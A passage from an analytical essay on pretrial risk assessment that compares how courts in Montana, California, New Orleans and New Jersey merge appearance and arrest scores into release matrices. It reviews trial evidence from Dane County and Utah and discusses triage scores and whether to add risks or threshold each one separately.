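Montana Judicial Branch's *Montana Pretrial Release Conditions Matrix* (2026) prints what happened at each score in cases that closed from 2023 to 2025. Turned around to show failures instead of successes, the figures are:

| Score | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed court and received a warrant | 7% | 10% | 16% | 30% | 47% | 51% |
| New arrest | 10% | 18% | 25% | 38% | 43% | 54% |

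Both scores sort people fairly well in Montana. But even at a score of 6, about half of the defendants did not miss court, and nearly half had no new arrest.

Results vary by place. Policy Research Associates' *Public Safety Assessment in Pennington County* (2025) reports that the arrest score predicted new arrests fairly well there, but the appearance score was poor at distinguishing people who would miss court from those who would come. Both scores worked better for white defendants than for Native American defendants. A county with a combined score might have found that its tool worked tolerably overall and never learned that it predicted attendance poorly.

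*Public safety assessment* (DeMichele, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2020) tested the PSA on 164,597 Kentucky cases and found its accuracy in line with generally accepted standards in the field. The link between the appearance score and missed court dates differed by race, but the paper concluded that this did not lead to disparate impact.

Accuracy in that sense usually means the AUC, which is easily confused with precision, the share of flagged people who go on to have the outcome. Kentucky's violence flag had a precision of 8.6 percent. A judge who took an AUC of 0.65 to mean that 65 percent of flagged people would be violent would overestimate the share who were by a factor of more than seven.

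### How a local matrix merges the scores

A release conditions matrix, also called a decision matrix, is a grid with the appearance score down the side and the arrest score across the top. Each cell gives a release level, and a second table lists the conditions for each level. In Montana, everyone gets court reminders. Level 2 adds a check-in at least once a month. Level 3 requires at least two check-ins a month and allows the judge to order secured bail unless the offence is minor.

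The table shows the levels that the published grids assign to the man with the bicycle, who scores 4 for missed court and 2 for new arrests, and the woman with the pending charge, who scores 2 and 3. The last column shows a third person with his missed-court score and her new-arrest score.

| Place | His level | Her level | Level for a 4 and a 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calaveras County, California | 1 | 1 | 1 |
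| Montana | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tuolumne County, California | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| New Orleans | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Calaveras County's *Sample Release Matrix, using the Public Safety Assessment (PSA)* and the matrix from Tuolumne County (2024) list identical success rates for each score. At one pair of scores, 73 percent of people are likely to appear and 85 percent are likely to stay free of arrest. The two counties still assign people with those scores to different levels, so the difference is due to policy and not risk. Each county also decides what a level requires, so Level 2 in one county may be milder than Level 2 in another.

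The table gives the objection some support. In each of the four places, the man and the woman get the same level, although their main risks differ. A judge who looks only at the level can't tell which risk is the main one, just as she couldn't with a combined score. She can still check the two separate scores, which a combined tool would not provide, but a busy judge may not.

Matrices also merge the scores by different rules. Calaveras County converts each score to a level separately and gives the defendant the stricter of the two. A score of up to 4 on either scale leads to Level 1, a 5 to Level 2 and a 6 to Level 3, and this rule reproduces every filled cell in the grid. In the City of New Orleans' *Decision-Making Matrix*, by contrast, two moderate risks can combine to raise the level. A 4 with a 2 leads to Level 2, and so does a 2 with a 3, but a 4 with a 3 leads to Level 3. A violence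 flag raises the level by one.

Montana's grid fits a policy in which one new arrest counts about as much as two missed court dates. This can be seen by adding the percentage of people arrested at a defendant's arrest score to 0.45 times the percentage who miss court at his appearance score. In all 25 filled cells, totals under 39 correspond to Level 1, totals from 39 to 60 to Level 2, and higher totals to Level 3. Multipliers from about 0.42 to 0.51 also work, with slightly different cut-offs.

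The Montana Judicial Branch says that the levels reflect how the state's Pretrial Advisory Committee allocated resources, and the committee may not have had any such formula in mind. The Calaveras rule, with the levels adjusted, also fits Montana's grid except in one cell, where a 5 on both scales gives Level 3. But even if the two-to-one rate is roughly right, it is hard to defend for every arrest, because the arrest score covers both assault and shoplifting.

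Montana partly corrects for this outside the grid. The judge may depart from the listed conditions if there is a violence flag or a serious charge, and a charge of assaulting a partner or family member leads to at least Level 2, whatever the scores. These rules would help in the case of the man accused of threatening his former partner, whose record might give him very low scores.

Matrices differ most on whether they include detention. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research advises courts never to put detention or money in a matrix. According to its guide, the law determines who is eligible for detention, so a judge should turn to the matrix only after deciding to release someone. Montana follows the advice on detention but not on money. In the New Jersey Courts framework, a 6 on either scale leads to a preliminary recommendation against release. The same appearance score can therefore lead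 to a recommendation of jail in New Jersey and two check-ins a month in Montana.

New Jersey's rule applies a separate threshold to each score instead of adding the scores, but crossing either threshold leads to the same recommendation. A judge who has to justify detention therefore still needs to check the scores to see which risk the defendant poses.

### What happened when judges saw the scores

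In the Dane County trial, court staff calculated the PSA for every case but gave it to the court only when the case number was even. They also supplied a recommendation for a signature bond or cash bail, which came from a local framework that merged the scores. The trial ran from mid-2017 to the end of 2019. Counts from the first year, published by Imai and colleagues, show almost no difference between the groups:

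| Outcome | Without the PSA (943 people) | With the PSA (948 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Missed court | 276 (29.3%) | 282 (29.7%) |
| New arrest | 264 (28.0%) | 259 (27.3%) |
| New violent arrest | 49 (5.2%) | 60 (6.3%) |

In an updated version of these data, the overall rate of missed court is 18 percent, so the rate in the first row is doubtful. But the final results, reported in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Danser, Greiner and colleagues, 2024), agree on the comparison. They show no significant change in missed dates, new arrests, violent arrests or days in jail. People were arrested again in 28 percent of cases with the PSA and 27 percent without it.

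The scores did affect decisions. Among people with an arrest score of 5, the share who received a signature bond fell from 58 percent to 45 percent when the court had the PSA, and the court instead asked most of those affected for $500 or less. Danser and colleagues offer two explanations for why outcomes did not change as well. The PSA may have ranked people poorly, since rates of missed court were surprisingly similar across the appearance scores. Bail may also have made little difference to behavior, since they estimate that only about 5 percent of people would fail under one bail decision but not under another. If so, even a perfect forecast could not have helped much.

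The second explanation fits the evidence from Philadelphia, where ending most requests for small cash bail did not increase missed court dates. It also suggests that the county used the wrong remedy for both risks. A separate appearance score might help more in a court that uses it to decide who gets a ride to the hearing.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) counts mistaken decisions in the updated first-year data. A signature bond was a mistake if the bad outcome followed, and cash bail was a mistake if the person would have avoided that outcome without it. Receiving the PSA did not significantly change the judge's error rate for any of the three outcomes. For missed court and for violence, automatically following the recommendation would have produced more errors than the judge made.

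The result for violence is weaker evidence against the framework than it seems. In the group without the PSA, the framework recommended cash bail in about 36 percent of cases, and the judge required it in 25 percent. When only 5 percent of people are arrested for violence, choosing bail less often will almost always produce fewer errors. Recommending bail for someone likely to miss court also counts as a mistake about violence if he isn't arrested for a violent offense. Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated one merged recommendation against each outcome separately, which is a version of the omitted-payoff problem.

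Utah's judges were much harsher than the tool recommended. The table shows the share of all cases in each group where they agreed with its recommendation.

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge without the PSA | Judge with the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Both for release on recognizance | 13.3% | 18.0% |
| Judge released, PSA did not recommend it | 5.0% | 5.6% |
| Judge required bail, PSA recommended release | 52.7% | 46.1% |
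| Both against release on recognizance | 29.0% | 30.3% |

Judges released 18.3 percent of people on recognizance without the PSA and 23.6 percent with it. When the tool recommended release, judges who could see the recommendation followed it 28 percent of the time, while judges who could not see it made the same choice 20 percent of the time.

Imai and colleagues also report new arrests within two years for each row of this table. The rows average about 16 percent without the PSA and 17 percent with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. For missed court dates and violent arrests, they compare the two groups by assigning weights to the harm of bail and of each outcome. For all three outcomes, the more harmful a court considers bail, the wider the range of assumptions under which decisions made with the PSA are better.

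These trials don't test whether separate scores work better than a combined one, because no group of judges received a combined score, but they show that separating the scores is not enough to improve outcomes. Changes in judges' behavior may also fade. *The Effect of Risk Assessment Scores on Judicial Behavior and Defendant Outcomes* (Sloan, Naufal and Caspers, 2025) examines a large Texas county that introduced a risk tool overnight. The use of non-monetary bonds rose by 6.5 percent and pretrial detention fell by 8.5 percent, but neither effect lasted more than two months.

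A score can also change how much people care about risk. In a 2021 experiment, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 2,140 members of the public to make simulated decisions about releasing defendants and granting government loans. Participants who saw a risk assessment in the pretrial task became more sensitive to increases in risk, which slightly widened the racial gap in detention. Besides learning more about each defendant, they gave risk more weight against other concerns, such as the defendant's liberty.

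Judges have more experience than these participants and may react differently. But if the effect carries over, the way a report presents two separate scores partly determines how a judge weighs them. For example, a report that prints a large number for new arrests and omits the harm of jail may lead her to give more weight to arrests. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research recommends presenting scores as the likelihood of success, perhaps partly for this reason.

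### Triage scores

In 2026 Imai and colleagues proposed an alternative to risk scores, the triage score, which takes account of what would happen under each possible decision and not only under release. They sort people into four groups by how they would respond to cash bail:

- "Safe" people would not be arrested again with or without bail.
- "Preventable" cases would be arrested only if released without bail.
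- "Backlash" cases would be arrested only if the judge required bail.
- "Hopeless" cases would be arrested either way.

A conventional risk score puts the last group together with the preventable cases because defendants in both would be arrested if released without bail, even though bail does some good only in the preventable cases.

Suppose two defendants each have a 30 percent chance of missing court without bail. Bail would reduce the first defendant's risk to 10 percent, because his aunt would put up the money and drive him to court. It would not change the second defendant's risk, because he misses hearings when his epilepsy is bad. A missed court date counts as a loss of 1 unit, and bail counts as a loss of 0.1 whatever happens afterwards.

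| | Expected cost without bail | Expected cost with bail | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| First defendant | 0.30 | 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20 | Bail |
| Second defendant | 0.30 | 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.40 | No bail |

A risk score would be 30 percent for both men and would lead to the same decision.

The framework can also include regret. Suppose the court adds a loss of 0.2 whenever it requires bail from someone who would have attended without it. The first defendant has a 70 percent chance of attending without bail, so regret adds 0.14 to the expected loss from requiring bail, bringing it to 0.34. Releasing him without bail then becomes the better choice.

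Researchers cannot observe the same person both with and without bail, so they cannot know for certain which group he belongs to. Imai and colleagues avoid this problem by requiring losses to be additive, meaning that the loss assigned to one possible outcome cannot depend on the other. The calculation then needs only the average outcome under each decision for people with similar files. Those averages are trustworthy only if the researchers know everything that influenced both the judge's decision and the outcome. This assumption is unusually plausible in Utah, where judges decided from a file that the researchers also obtained. The researchers used a language model to turn the police affidavits into numbers they could adjust for.

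Their main results concern new arrests, but they repeat the analysis for missed court dates and for violent arrests. Each time, they set the cost of the outcome under release to 1 and measure everything else relative to it. This is convenient for studying one outcome at a time, but it leaves out the comparison a judge has to make between missed court and crime. The general framework allows several kinds of outcome. Their example distinguishes violent from other arrests, and a court could add missed dates in the same way.

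Applied to both goals, the idea looks like this. For each possible decision d, add

cost of d + h × P(F if d) + k × P(C if d)

where F is a missed court date, C is a new arrest, and h and k are the harms of each. The court then picks the decision with the lowest total. Take defendants A (30 percent risk of missing court, 5 percent of a new arrest) and B (the reverse), whose combined scores were equal. Let h be 1 and k be 10. Suppose reminders cost 0.01 and cut missed dates by a fifth, while electronic monitoring costs 0.5, including the burden on the defendant, and cuts new arrests by a third.

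| | Release only | Reminders | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| B | 3.05 | 3.05 | 2.55 |

A should get reminders and B should get a monitor. But if an arrest counts only twice as much as a missed date, as Montana's grid roughly implies, the total harm is 0.95 from monitoring B and 0.65 from releasing him. With these invented effects, monitoring B is worthwhile only if an arrest is more than five times as bad as a missed date, which data on defendants cannot settle.

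Imai and colleagues leave these values to decision-makers and do not offer a finished score for any court. In their earlier analysis of Dane County, they concluded that the PSA's recommendations might be needlessly severe unless the county gave enough weight to preventing new crimes and missed court dates.

A triage score also needs much better evidence than a risk score. A county would have to know how each measure changes each outcome for each kind of defendant, and good evidence on supervision and monitoring is scarce. A court can at least check the forecast for release alone against its records.

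### Adding the risks or testing each one

A court can either put a value on each harm and add them up, or set a separate limit for each risk, such as 15 percent for a serious crime and 60 percent for a missed court date. With separate limits, it jails someone only if at least one of his risks exceeds its limit.

The two approaches are similar because setting separate limits still involves choosing weights, even if only implicitly. Suppose that jailing a person does harm J and would certainly prevent a harm of size H. Jail is then justified when the risk of that harm is above J/H. If the limits are 15 percent for a new crime and 60 percent for a missed court date, and J is the same for both, whoever set them was in effect treating the crime as four times as harmful as the missed date.

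What differs is how the risks combine. Let p and q be a defendant's two risks and s and t their limits. With separate limits, the court jails him if p/s or q/t is more than 1. If it adds the costs, it jails him when

p/s + q/t > 1

Consider a court that tolerates up to a 15 percent risk of missing court and up to a 15 percent risk of a serious crime. A defendant with a 12 percent risk of each passes both tests. But each risk is 0.8 of its limit, so the two add up to 1.6, and a court that jailed anyone whose total exceeded 1 would jail him.

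Supporters of adding can say that this is the right result, because both harms are real and the public bears them together. It seems arbitrary to jail a man with risks of 16 and 0 percent and release one with risks of 14 and 14. Stating the weights also lets people dispute them. A public defender can object that the county gives too little weight to the harm of a month in jail, which she could not do if the county used a grid with unstated weights.

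The best reply is that a legal limit can be a rule about which reasons a court may act on, rather than an estimate of where detention starts to do more good than harm. The bookkeeper would have a high combined risk in any sum that gave arrests much weight, yet federal law forbids a judge to jail her. Adding the risks could also leave a defendant with no definite claim to rebut, because he could be jailed on the total even if neither risk alone is high enough to justify it.

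Supporters of adding can account for some of this by putting the law into the formula. In New York, the harm of a new arrest, k, would be set to zero. In a federal case like the bookkeeper's, k would be zero when deciding on jail but not when deciding on milder conditions. This works, but the legal limits then determine who can be jailed, and the sum is used only to choose among the remaining options.

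That division seems sensible, and Montana's procedure already resembles it. A judge there can consider detention only in capital cases and uses the matrix to choose conditions for everyone else. In the bookkeeper's case, the judge would first rule out jail and then weigh the burden of each permitted condition against the frauds it might prevent.
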